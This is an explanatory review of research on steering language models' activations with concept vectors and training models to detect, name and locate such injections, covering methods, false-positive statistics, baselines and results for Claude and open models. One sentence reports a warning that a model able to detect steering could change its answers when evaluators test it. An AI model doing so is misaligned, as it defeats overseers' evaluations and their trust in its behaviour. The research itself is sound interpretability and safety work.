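# Training language models to detect and describe perturbations to their own activations

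## How researchers perturb a model's activations and score its reports

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. In between, it computes a long series of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change these numbers while it runs. Researchers often add to the activations a set of numbers that represents a concept, such as anger or politeness, which shifts the model's output towards that concept. This practice is called activation steering, and adding the numbers is called an injection.

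More recently, researchers have tested whether a model can report the injection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), told models that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and the best of them detected and named the concept in about one trial in five. Several groups have since fine-tuned models for the task, training each finished model a little further on its own perturbed runs, with the correct report as the answer. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, argue that a model with reliable reports could act as its own monitor. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, also hoped that such reports would make models more transparent. In a larger follow-up study, *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa warned that a model that detects steering could adjust its answers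 when evaluators use steering to test it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the open model Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part called the MLP, which works on each position separately.

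Each part reads the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point in the stack, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

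Each layer passes information to later layers by adding vectors to the residual stream, so researchers can intervene by adding a vector of their own. Nothing in the stream marks which vectors came from a layer and which from a researcher. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added once, at one layer and one token, remains available to all later layers. Attention can carry its effects to later tokens. A forward pass is a complete run from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token, and the model makes one for each token it writes.

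### Making a concept vector and adding it

Turner and colleagues described the basic steering method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Middle layers worked best.

The detection experiments mostly use a version of this method that Lindsey adopted. To make a vector for "ocean", the researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about ocean" and records the residual stream at the last token before the reply begins. That recording also reflects much that is unrelated to oceans, such as the fact that someone has asked a question and an answer comes next. To remove this, the researcher repeats the procedure with neutral words and subtracts the average of those recordings.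 Rivera and Africa used 152 neutral words, including table, bread and hammer, while Hahami and colleagues used 50. For ideas that one word cannot capture, such as deterministic versus probabilistic algorithms, Hahami and colleagues instead averaged over sentences that illustrate the idea and subtracted the average over sentences that illustrate its opposite.

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two neutral words give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), so that their mean is (1, 1, 1), and that the concept gives (3, 1, 0). The concept vector v is the difference:

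v = (3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The injection itself is one line. If H is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, and α (alpha) is the injection strength, the perturbed stream H' is

H' = H + αv

With H = (0, 2, 1) and α = 2, this gives (0, 2, 1) + (4, 0, −2) = (4, 2, −1). The second number stays the same because the concept and the neutral words did not differ there. All later layers then compute from (4, 2, −1) as though the earlier layers had produced it.

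Strengths vary widely between studies, largely because some researchers first divide v by its length and others don't. The length of (2, 0, −1) is √5, about 2.24, so the rescaled vector is (0.89, 0, −0.45), and a strength of 2 shifts the stream less than half as far as it would without rescaling. Rivera's first experiment rescaled its vectors and used strengths from 40 to 100. Rivera and Africa didn't rescale theirs and trained with strengths from 0.5 to 16. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, also kept the raw difference, and settled on a strength of 1. These figures therefore don't show whether one model is more sensitive than another.

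The layer and the token positions also matter. Rivera injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, reasoning that concepts have formed by that depth and enough layers remain to process the addition. Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reply. Thompson and colleagues object that a model steered toward love, for example, during its reply may start writing about love and then infer the injection from its own text, or may answer "yes" only because that answer leads to talking about love. They therefore injected only over the prompt. Rivera's first experiment injected only at the last token of the prompt.

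### From a perturbed run to a training example

A training example consists of a prompt, an injection (or none) and a target answer. In Rivera's first experiment, the prompt might be "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is it?" The code adds the vector for "ocean" at layer 20 of 32 during the forward pass, and the target is "I detect an injected thought about ocean." Half of the examples have no injection, and their target is "I do not detect any injected thoughts." Without these examples, the model could succeed in training by always claiming an injection.

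With the vector in place, the model assigns a probability to each token of the target. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is about 2.3 for a token with probability 0.1 and about 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. The training algorithm then adjusts each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Hahami and colleagues use a single target token, the number i of the perturbed sentence, so their loss is −log p(i | prompt).

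In all these experiments the trainable weights belong to a LoRA adapter. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the technique in *LoRA* (2021) to avoid retraining every weight of a very large model. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the formula compactly. If a frozen weight matrix θ₀ turns an input x into θ₀x, the adapted model computes

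y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

where θ_A squeezes x down to a short list of r numbers and θ_B expands the list again. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, nearly 17 million weights, an adapter with r = 32 has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. θ_B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until the first update. Researchers can also switch the adapter off afterwards, which gives them an exact untrained twin for comparison.

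Training changes a model's weights, so the concept vector that represented "car" at the start may no longer represent it at the end. Thompson and colleagues therefore recomputed their training vectors every 50 steps, and again before each test. Training can also teach a model to respond to the wording of the question instead of to its activations. Rivera found this when training on one prompt, and so used five phrasings. Thompson and colleagues combined 20 explanations with 20 instructions, some of which assign arbitrary answer words, such as "east" for a detected injection and "west" for none. Arbitrary words also make it harder for a model to succeed by favouring "yes".

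This training is supervised. The researcher knows the correct report, having made the injection, and training raises the probability of that exact sentence. In training by reward, the model would instead write its own answers, and the algorithm would make the ones a grader marked correct more likely. A model that almost never produced a correct report would then receive little reward to learn from, whereas supervised training supplies the correct report from the first step. The drawback of supervised training is that the wording of a report is not evidence of detection, because a trained model that outputs "I detect an injected thought" is reproducing a sentence that a researcher wrote. The evidence is whether the model produces that sentence on the right runs and names the right concept.

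### Four questions and what guessing would score

Researchers put four questions to a model under injection, and guessing earns a different score on each.

| Question | Correct answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: is there an injection? | "Yes" on perturbed runs, "no" on clean runs | 50%, if half the runs are clean |
| Identify: which concept is it? | The concept's name | Near 0% for free answers, 25% with four options |
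| Localise: which of N sentences has it? | The number of the perturbed sentence | 1/N: 10% for ten sentences, 20% for five |
| Compare strengths: which of two injections is stronger? | The number of the sentence with the larger α | 50% |

The detection rate, the share of perturbed runs on which the model reports an injection, is informative only when compared with the false-positive rate, the share of clean runs on which it claims one. A model that always answers "yes" has a rate of 100% on both. Rivera and Africa formalize the trade-off with a simplified statistical model. Ordinary activations already vary from prompt to prompt along the direction v, and an injection shifts them along it by an amount proportional to α. If the ordinary variation is normally distributed, a detector with a threshold two standard deviations above the average reports an injection on about 2% of clean runs. It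 detects 16% of injections that shift the activations by one standard deviation, 50% of those that shift them by two, and 98% of those that shift them by four. Detection can therefore rise steeply over a narrow range of strengths, and lowering the threshold increases both detections and false positives.

Identification scores can overstate a model's ability to report on its own activations, even though a free answer could be any word and a guess would rarely be right. The added vector can make the model output the word whether or not anything inside the model registers an anomaly. As Macar and colleagues remark in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), it is no surprise that a model can output "bread" after a researcher adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. They therefore measure how often a model both detects and names the concept, and how often it names the concept when the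 researcher has already written the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, checks whether a model names the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone.

An identification rate depends on its denominator. If a model detects 80 of 100 injections and names 60 correctly, its identification rate is 60% of all perturbed runs but 75% of detected ones. Rivera's first paper defines the rate the second way and also gives an overall success rate calculated the first way. Studies are best compared by the share of all perturbed runs. Researchers must also decide what counts as a correct name. Rivera's first experiment required an affirmative phrase such as "I detect", followed by the concept word itself, with no negation. The phrase had to come first so that the model could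 not name the concept and then deduce the injection from it. Rivera and Africa used both a keyword matcher and a second language model as judge, which could accept a near miss such as "affection" for "love". When they checked 200 verdicts by hand, the errors included replies like "I detect nothing", which the scoring had counted as detections.

Localisation and strength comparison avoid much of this trouble, because every possible answer is a sentence number. Hahami and colleagues show the model up to ten numbered sentences and inject the vector over the tokens of one. They repeat the trial with the same sentences until they have injected into each one, so with ten sentences a model that always answers "3" scores exactly 10%. For strength comparison, they inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, then swap the strengths and repeat the trial. A model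 that always picks sentence 1 gets one of the two trials right. Both tasks presuppose an injection, so they cannot show whether a model would report one unprompted or correctly report none when nothing was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses this by including trials without an injection, where the correct answer is "none", and scores those answers separately from the sentence numbers.

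### Four kinds of false alarm

Researchers use "false positive" for errors that arise in different ways, and a model can make one kind constantly and never make another. The simplest kind is when a model claims an injection on a clean run, where researchers added nothing to its activations. The false-positive rate counts only this kind.

A second test uses random noise. Rivera and Africa inject a random vector scaled to the length of a concept vector, and they count "no injection detected" as the right answer because the vector has no meaning. This choice is disputable, since the activations were still altered and a tool meant to catch tampering ought to report that. Hahami and colleagues treat noise as something to detect in some of their training runs, where the model must locate the sentence that received it. Not reporting noise is therefore correct under one scheme and a miss under the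 other, so a low alarm rate on noise shows that a detector is selective for concepts, but not that it is accurate.

The third test puts a false suggestion in the prompt. The researcher injects one concept, such as fear, and writes "I am injecting a thought about 'joy'. Do you detect it?" A vector is present, so the model is right to report an injection, but agreeing that the concept is joy counts as a false alarm. A model that fails this test is relying on the prompt rather than its activations.

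An injection can push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Researchers also check for this yes-bias by asking unrelated questions while the vector is in place. Hahami and colleagues ask whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Thompson and colleagues use general facts, questions about the model itself such as "Do you need to eat?", and questions about introspection that the model could answer without any access to its present state. Clean runs cannot reveal the bias, because it exists only while the vector is in place. A model that answers "yes" to everything under injection and "no" to everything otherwise would still score perfectly on the usual two measures, with 100% detection and no false positives on clean runs. Hahami and colleagues present evidence that yes-bias accounts for the apparent detections of at least one small untrained model.

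### How much zero false alarms can show

Rivera and Africa tested each model for false positives on 125 clean runs. A model that produced none could still have a true false-positive rate above 0%. With a true rate of 1%, for example, it would have about a 28% chance of producing none in 125 runs (0.99^125).

The highest plausible value of the true rate p is the one at which 125 runs would produce no false alarms 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹²⁵ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 2.4%. The same problem arises when a drug trial records no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for it. With no events among n participants, and n above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3/n. This gives 2.4% for 125 runs, 5% for the 60 clean runs of Rivera's first experiment, and 6% for the 50 noise vectors that Rivera and Africa inject into each model. A bound of 0.1% would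 require 3,000 clean runs without an alarm.

The 2.4% figure may be too low, because the calculation assumes independent trials. Clean runs contain no concept that could vary between trials, and Rivera and Africa list five wordings of the detection question, so many of their 125 runs are probably close repeats.

A false-positive rate of 2.4% would matter in deployment, because most runs would presumably involve no steering. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is steered and that a detector catches 95% of those. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 steered runs but also raise about 2,400 false alarms, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false.

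## What models detect without training

Training has to improve on what the same model could already report, and that baseline depends heavily on the question. Some untrained models give no usable answer when asked whether anything was injected into their activations, but can pick the perturbed sentence out of a list of ten. In one open model, a longer prompt alone raised the average probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9%.

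### Lindsey's test on Claude models

Most later studies build on the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) use a similar prompt in *Latent Introspection*, but also tell the model that they inject a thought about a specific word on 50% of trials and nothing on the rest. A model that believed this would have no reason to favour either answer, but untrained chat models lean strongly towards "no".

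Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words and injected each one from just before the question until the end of the reply. He tested nine production versions of Claude, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, at many layers and strengths. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed the injection before mentioning the concept word.

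Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best, at about 20%. No production model claimed an injection in 100 control trials, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. The 20% comes from the most favourable setting Lindsey found when he compared layers and strengths, with the vector added about two-thirds of the way through the layers at a strength of 2 or 4. Most other settings scored lower. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how later models would do.

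At low injection strengths, Opus 4.1 typically reported nothing. At high strengths, it lost track of the question and wrote about the concept, or produced garbled text. Sometimes it denied detecting anything in a reply that the vector had visibly influenced. With "ocean" injected, for instance, it followed its denial by saying that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey checked two ways a model could score well without detecting anything. The first was a general bias toward saying "yes", but Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" to unrelated questions more often while the vectors were in place. The second was that the vector might make any reply that leads to the concept more likely, and claiming an injection is the easiest way to mention it. To test this, he changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18% (9 of 50 trials), too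 close to the original 20% to show a difference.

When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injections, injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. So even in Opus 4.1, an injection could add far more "yes" answers than detections when the question was vague.

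Vectors without a clear meaning also produced some reports. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only after Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their direction reversed worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the words the model named followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up, but thinks the detection may be genuine.

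Some of the variation between models seems to come from post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw predictors Lindsey tested claimed injections so often on runs without one that none scored above zero after he subtracted false positives. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better, although several of these had many false positives. To make comparisons between models fairer, Lindsey suggested a light round of explicit training for introspection, which might remove differences caused by quirks of post-training. He left open how well a fine-tuned model's skill would carry over to other introspective tasks.

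### A "yes" that doesn't reach the output

Lindsey counted written replies, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probabilities behind the reply in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers and 32 billion weights. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening exchange, then removed it and asked about an injection. A language model stores its processing of earlier tokens so that attention can use it later, and only this store still carried traces of the vector. The vector had been removed by then, so it could not directly affect the answer. The researchers had also fixed the text of the opening exchange, so the model could not infer the injection from strange words of its own. They wrote the start of the answer, "The answer is", and recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token. Their percentages are average probabilities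 over nine concepts, not shares of replies, so they can't be compared directly with Lindsey's 20%.

Given a plain description of the experiment, the model answered "yes" with probability 0.2% on clean runs and 0.3% on injected ones, so its replies alone gave almost no sign of detection. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The probability of "yes" began to differ between injected and clean runs at about layer 48, and the gap was widest around layers 58 to 62. There, the probability approached 100% on injected runs, but it dropped sharply over the last two or three layers.

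Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop but test none of them. Post-training may discourage claims of unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the training text, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They also report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald saw a similar late suppression in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

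Some of the signal reached the output when the prompt included a document containing an explanation of how a transformer can access its own earlier states and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% on injected runs and 0.8% on clean ones. The probability of a correct answer, averaged equally over the two kinds of run, was about 70%, compared with 50.1% with the plain description and 50% for guessing.

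The researchers tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six background texts. The results make it unlikely that the model learned to introspect from the document. The best prompt, at 84%, paired meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. That question is also easier, because injecting "bread" makes the concept of bread more prominent, so a model could correctly answer "yes" without detecting any tampering. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights, it did about as well as with the true description. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

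Injection moved the Qwen model's answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and noise vectors of the same length barely affected its answer about injection, so injection did not simply push the model towards "yes". Answers to questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. The answer about injection moved by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts it moved less than the answers to these questions. Injection may therefore have more effect where the model is already unsure.

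The late layers also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and shuffled the order between trials. Under the most favourable prompt, readings at layer 62 identified programming on 99.9% of the trials in which it was injected, death on 89% and truth on 86%, but never cats or bread. The readings contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine every time. With that prompt, detection was no better than guessing, so a prompt that helps with naming need not help with detecting. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such readings show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

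Researchers can also raise detection rates without training by editing activations. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues removed the activation directions associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%.

### When every question gets a push

Experiments on small models need stricter controls. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B by injecting a vector over one sentence and asking the model, as a yes-or-no question, whether it had detected an injected thought there. The researchers compared the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, for "YES" and "NO". On clean runs, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher, and they counted any shift towards "YES" from that baseline as a detection. With the vector injected at layer 0 at a strength of 5, accuracy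 was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then kept the injections and asked factual questions whose correct answer is "no". At the same layer and strength, the injection moved the balance towards "YES" by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the difference between them averaged −0.01. The difference matters more than the correlation, because the correlation would still have been near 1 if the shift on the question about injected thoughts had always been twice as large as the other, yet half of that shift would have counted as evidence of detection. Since the average difference was about zero, the shift gave no evidence of detection.

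The name "yes-bias" fits these results only loosely. At the most successful setting, a shift of 3.19 from a starting point of −3.96 still leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77 on average, which corresponds to a probability of about 32% for "YES" if those are the only two answers. The 97.3% therefore holds only relative to the model's usual preference for "NO". Averaged over the strengths, injections shifted the balance towards "YES" only at layers 0 and 4. At layer 8 and later, they shifted it towards "NO" by up to 0.42, again almost equally on both kinds of question. In this model, then, an injection moves all yes-or-no answers together, in a direction that depends on the layer.

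Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no such effect. Hahami and colleagues, in their later paper on fine-tuning, suggest that the bias may not arise in models with enough capacity. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model's factual answers stayed stable, which fits that idea. Injection depth may also explain the difference, since Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The closest layer tested in the Llama experiment was 20 of 32, where detection accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 50.5% at every strength. At that depth, the small model showed neither a bias towards "YES" nor any detection.

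### Asking where instead of whether

A bias towards answering yes does not help a model identify which sentence contains an injected vector, so Victor Godet tested localisation with five sentences. Hahami and colleagues adopted the design in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using ten sentences and the same Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test. With the vector injected at layer 2 and a strength of 5, the model named the right sentence on 88% of trials, where chance is 10%. It scored 76% at layer 3, and 65% at layer 4 with a strength of 8. For injections at layer 11 and later, accuracy was at or below chance.

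The strength comparison gave a similar pattern. With strengths of 7 and 3, the model picked the stronger injection on 83% of trials at layer 3, but its accuracy averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has usable information about early-layer injections that the yes-or-no question did not reveal.

The 88% is the best result among 77 combinations of layer and strength. In the fine-tuning paper, untrained Llama 8B reached 100% at its best combination but averaged only 16.8% across all of them. The measured gain from training would therefore depend heavily on which figure is used as the baseline.

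The localisation test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, also includes clean runs, where the correct answer is "none". They listed ten words, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and read the model's first answer token. They repeated this with digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal and shuffled order, to check that models weren't relying on a fixed match between labels and positions. The table gives averages over these six labellings, except for random vectors, which they tested only with digits in normal order.

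| Untrained model | Named the right position | Answered "none" on clean runs | Named the right position for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 0% |

All three models scored above the 10% expected from guessing positions at random, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers searched the English vocabulary for concepts that each model located well, kept the best 300, and drew the test concepts from those. The injections were also very strong, three to six times the length of the activation they modified. Accuracy on clean runs was measured on only 30 prompts per labelling and varied widely. Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of clean runs with letters in normal order, but with shuffled digits it did so on only 13% and named a position on nearly all the rest.

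Random vectors scored below 10% because the models mostly answered "none", as they did on clean runs. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not simply respond to any large disturbance. The result is stronger than Lindsey's, in which Opus 4.1 reported some random vectors. In a second control, Zou and colleagues put the concept's word into the list and injected nothing. The models scored only 1% to 11% at naming its position, so the presence of the word does not explain their success.

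Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a harder objection, that a model might detect only that something is odd, without distinguishing a change in its activations from a change in its input. To test this, they add prompt manipulations that match the injections. A model that detects only oddness should flag both, while a model with access to its own states should flag only the injections. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, models that reproduced Lindsey's result could not reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations. The controls by Zou and colleagues do not rule out a detector that responds to odd meanings from any source. Their random vectors show that the direction of a change matters, but that would also be true of such a detector. Their word replacements are hardly odd, because a new word in a list of unrelated words does not clash with anything.

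### Which baseline fits which claim

The fair baseline for a claim that training improved detection is the same model before training, with the same prompt, layer and strength. Lindsey's 20% is not a fair baseline for a small open model, because it comes from a different model at its best setting and counts only replies that also named the concept. Detection rates in small models also need a control for bias toward answering yes. Without one, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B would appear to detect 97.3% of injections.

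The Qwen model's replies scored near zero while its late layers carried a clear signal, and a longer prompt brought out part of that signal. A before-and-after comparison on one plain prompt would make all of it look like a result of training. To show that training gave a model a new ability, a study needs to compare the trained model with the untrained model's best score over several prompts, along with a logit lens reading of its late layers. A higher score after training could mean that training brought out an existing ability or that it created a new one. Macar and colleagues regard the training results of Rivera and Africa as support for their view that models have more of this ability than they show by default. Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their tests because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism specific to the task.

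The baseline for claims about naming is how often the untrained model names what was injected, under the same injection, when researchers have already written into its response the admission that it detects something.

The baseline for localisation is chance accuracy. An untrained model's best score shows whether it can do the task under any condition, and its average score shows how well it does across conditions. Untrained Llama 8B already reaches 100% at its best setting, so training can only widen the range of layers and strengths at which it succeeds. Llama 1B's best untrained score was 15.4% with ten sentences, so a large gain from training would be better evidence of a new ability.

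A test of whether a trained model could serve as a monitor must allow "none" as an answer. The trained model would need to beat the untrained models tested by Zou and colleagues, which were right on 63% to 89% of clean runs and raised false alarms on the other 11% to 37%.

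## Training seven open models to report injected concepts

Lindsey left open whether explicit training would make a model's reports more reliable. In November 2025, Rivera tried it on DeepSeek 7B, an open chat model. Rivera injected each concept at layer 20, only at the last prompt token, so the model wrote its reply without further steering. Before training, the model reported an injection on 1.2% of injected runs and 6.7% of clean runs, and it named the right concept on 0.4% of injected runs. After training, it reported 95% of injections, named 85% of the concepts, and made no false claims in 60 clean runs. The test concepts, such as tornado, octopus and galaxy, were not in the training data.

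Part of that jump probably came from the model no longer denying that it could detect thoughts. When Rivera asked about injected thoughts, the untrained model typically replied that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts. It did better when Rivera put worked examples in the prompt or gave it a different role. Rivera concluded that post-training had taught the model to deny having internal states. If so, the untrained scores partly reflect that denial.

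One model and 60 clean runs are weak evidence for a general claim, so Rivera (full surname Fonseca Rivera) ran a larger study with David Africa. In *Steering Awareness* (2025; third version, March 2026), they trained seven instruction-tuned open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights each.

### The data and the training recipe

The training data use 500 concepts in 21 categories, including 40 concrete nouns such as hammer and umbrella, 35 verbs, 30 abstract ideas such as truth and courage, and 90 words from languages other than English. The researchers add each concept's vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, for example at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 54 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

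As in the first experiment, they add the vector only at the last token of the prompt. A model predicts the first token of its reply from that position, so the layers above the injection can turn the vector directly into the start of a report, such as "I detect". The concept's name usually comes a few tokens later, at positions where the vector was not added, so attention has to carry the information there from the prompt.

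The 6,000 open-ended detection examples come in four kinds.

| Kind of run | Share | Examples | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector, plain question | 50% | 3,000 | The injected concept |
| Concept vector, question suggests a different concept (mismatch) | 25% | 1,500 | The injected concept, not the suggested one |
| Random vector of the same length (noise) | 12.5% | 750 | No injection |
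| No vector (clean) | 12.5% | 750 | No injection |

The 3,000 plain examples pair each of the 500 concepts with each of six strengths (0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). Fonseca Rivera and Africa count the mismatch runs as negative examples, but in their sample reply for such a run, the model still reports an injection ("I detect a thought about fear, not joy"). On that reading, only the clean and noise runs train the model to report no injection. The correct answer includes a detection on three-quarters of all these examples, so a model that always claimed an injection would often be right.

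Another 828 examples are multiple-choice questions about which concept, if any, is present. The researchers built them from sets of three related concepts, such as Mount Everest, a mountain, and Mount Fuji. To answer correctly, a model has to distinguish a specific thing from its general category and from a similar thing, which is harder than distinguishing unrelated concepts.

Training only on these questions could damage a model's other abilities, so half of the 13,656 training examples are ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, with no injection. The other 6,828 are introspection examples. Several models still lost general ability and became easier to steer.

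The researchers trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter applied to all the attention and MLP matrices. They made four passes through the data in batches of 16, which comes to about 3,400 weight updates, fewer than the roughly 4,500 they report. After each pass, they saved the adapter and measured detection on 50 concepts outside the training set. They kept the best of the four versions. Detection rose from 0% to 70% in the first pass and reached 80% to 90% in the next two. The fourth pass added less than two points. If any of those 50 concepts were also in the final test, the final scores would be slightly too high, because the researchers would have chosen the adapter partly on its test results.

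The researchers scored every reply in two ways, with a list of text patterns (13 for a claimed detection and 14 for a denial) and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model whose verdict took priority. They told GPT-4o-mini whether each run contained an injection, which may have made it score ambiguous replies generously. This probably had little effect on the detection rates, because the pattern list didn't use that information and the two methods agreed on more than 99% of verdicts. The identification rates are more vulnerable to this bias, because the researchers relied on GPT-4o-mini to accept near misses in naming the concept.

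### Results on 121 new concepts

The researchers tested each trained model on 121 concepts left out of training. Their settings list four injection strengths for testing (1, 2, 4 and 8), which makes up to 484 injected runs per model, plus 125 clean runs. The main test question was "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", which was also the most frequent question in training. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds and averaged the detection rates.

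| Model | Injection layer | Untrained detection | Trained detection | Concept named | Named, as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43 of 64 | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| QwQ 32B | 43 of 64 | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 of 42 | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54 of 80 | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 84% |
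| DeepSeek 7B | 20 of 30 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 of 32 | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 67% |

No trained model claimed an injection on any of its clean runs. The last column is the naming rate divided by the detection rate. This ratio varies much less between models than the detection rate does, so the models differ mainly in how often they notice an injection. DeepSeek 7B misses half of the injections, but when it reports one, it names the concept correctly about as often as Llama 3 70B does.

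Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models score higher than the smaller ones, by more than 40 points for Llama. Size predicts little across families, since Qwen 2.5 7B nearly matches a Llama model ten times its size, and Gemma 2 9B is the best at naming concepts.

The detection rates varied by 0.4 to 1.8 points across the five training runs. This small spread reflects only the adapter's random starting values, the order of the examples, and the random dropout of connections during training. The test concepts and their vectors stayed the same, so the spread does not measure how much the scores would change with a different set of 121 words.

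The untrained column is a low estimate of what these models could already do, because it comes from short questions that don't explain injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a longer prompt and got much better detection from a model related to Qwen 2.5 32B. Even with that prompt, the related model's average probability of a correct "yes" stayed below 40%, so training very probably improved Qwen 2.5 32B's detection, though perhaps not by the full 88 points in the table.

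The baseline for naming has a different gap. Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not report how often their untrained models name the concept when a researcher has already written the start of the answer, admitting to an injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes this control. Some of the 71.2% for Qwen 2.5 32B may therefore be an ordinary effect of steering that appears once training has taught the model to make the admission.

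They also did not ask unrelated yes-or-no questions with the vector in place. Hahami and colleagues found that a general push towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection in untrained Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the weakest model here. Trained models name the right concept too often for this push to explain everything, but it could still account for some of the detections without a correct name, which make up about a third of Llama 3 8B's detections.

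### How new the test concepts were

Fonseca Rivera and Africa divide the 121 test concepts into five suites and give separate scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test suite | Concepts | Examples | Detected | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | violin, cactus, telescope | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Abstract ideas | 15 | justice, entropy, mercy | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| Verbs and adjectives | 15 | running, fragile, cold | 86.7% | 68.3% |
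| Formats and specialist fields | 16 | SQL queries, chess notation, legal language | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Words in 13 languages | 65 | Hund, Acqua, Mbwa | 91.5% | 76.9% |

Detection remains strong in every suite, but naming scores 17 points lower on verbs and adjectives than on everyday objects. The prompt used to make the vectors may be one reason. "Tell me about violin" is close to a normal request, but "Tell me about fragile" is odd, so the recorded activations may represent the word less cleanly.

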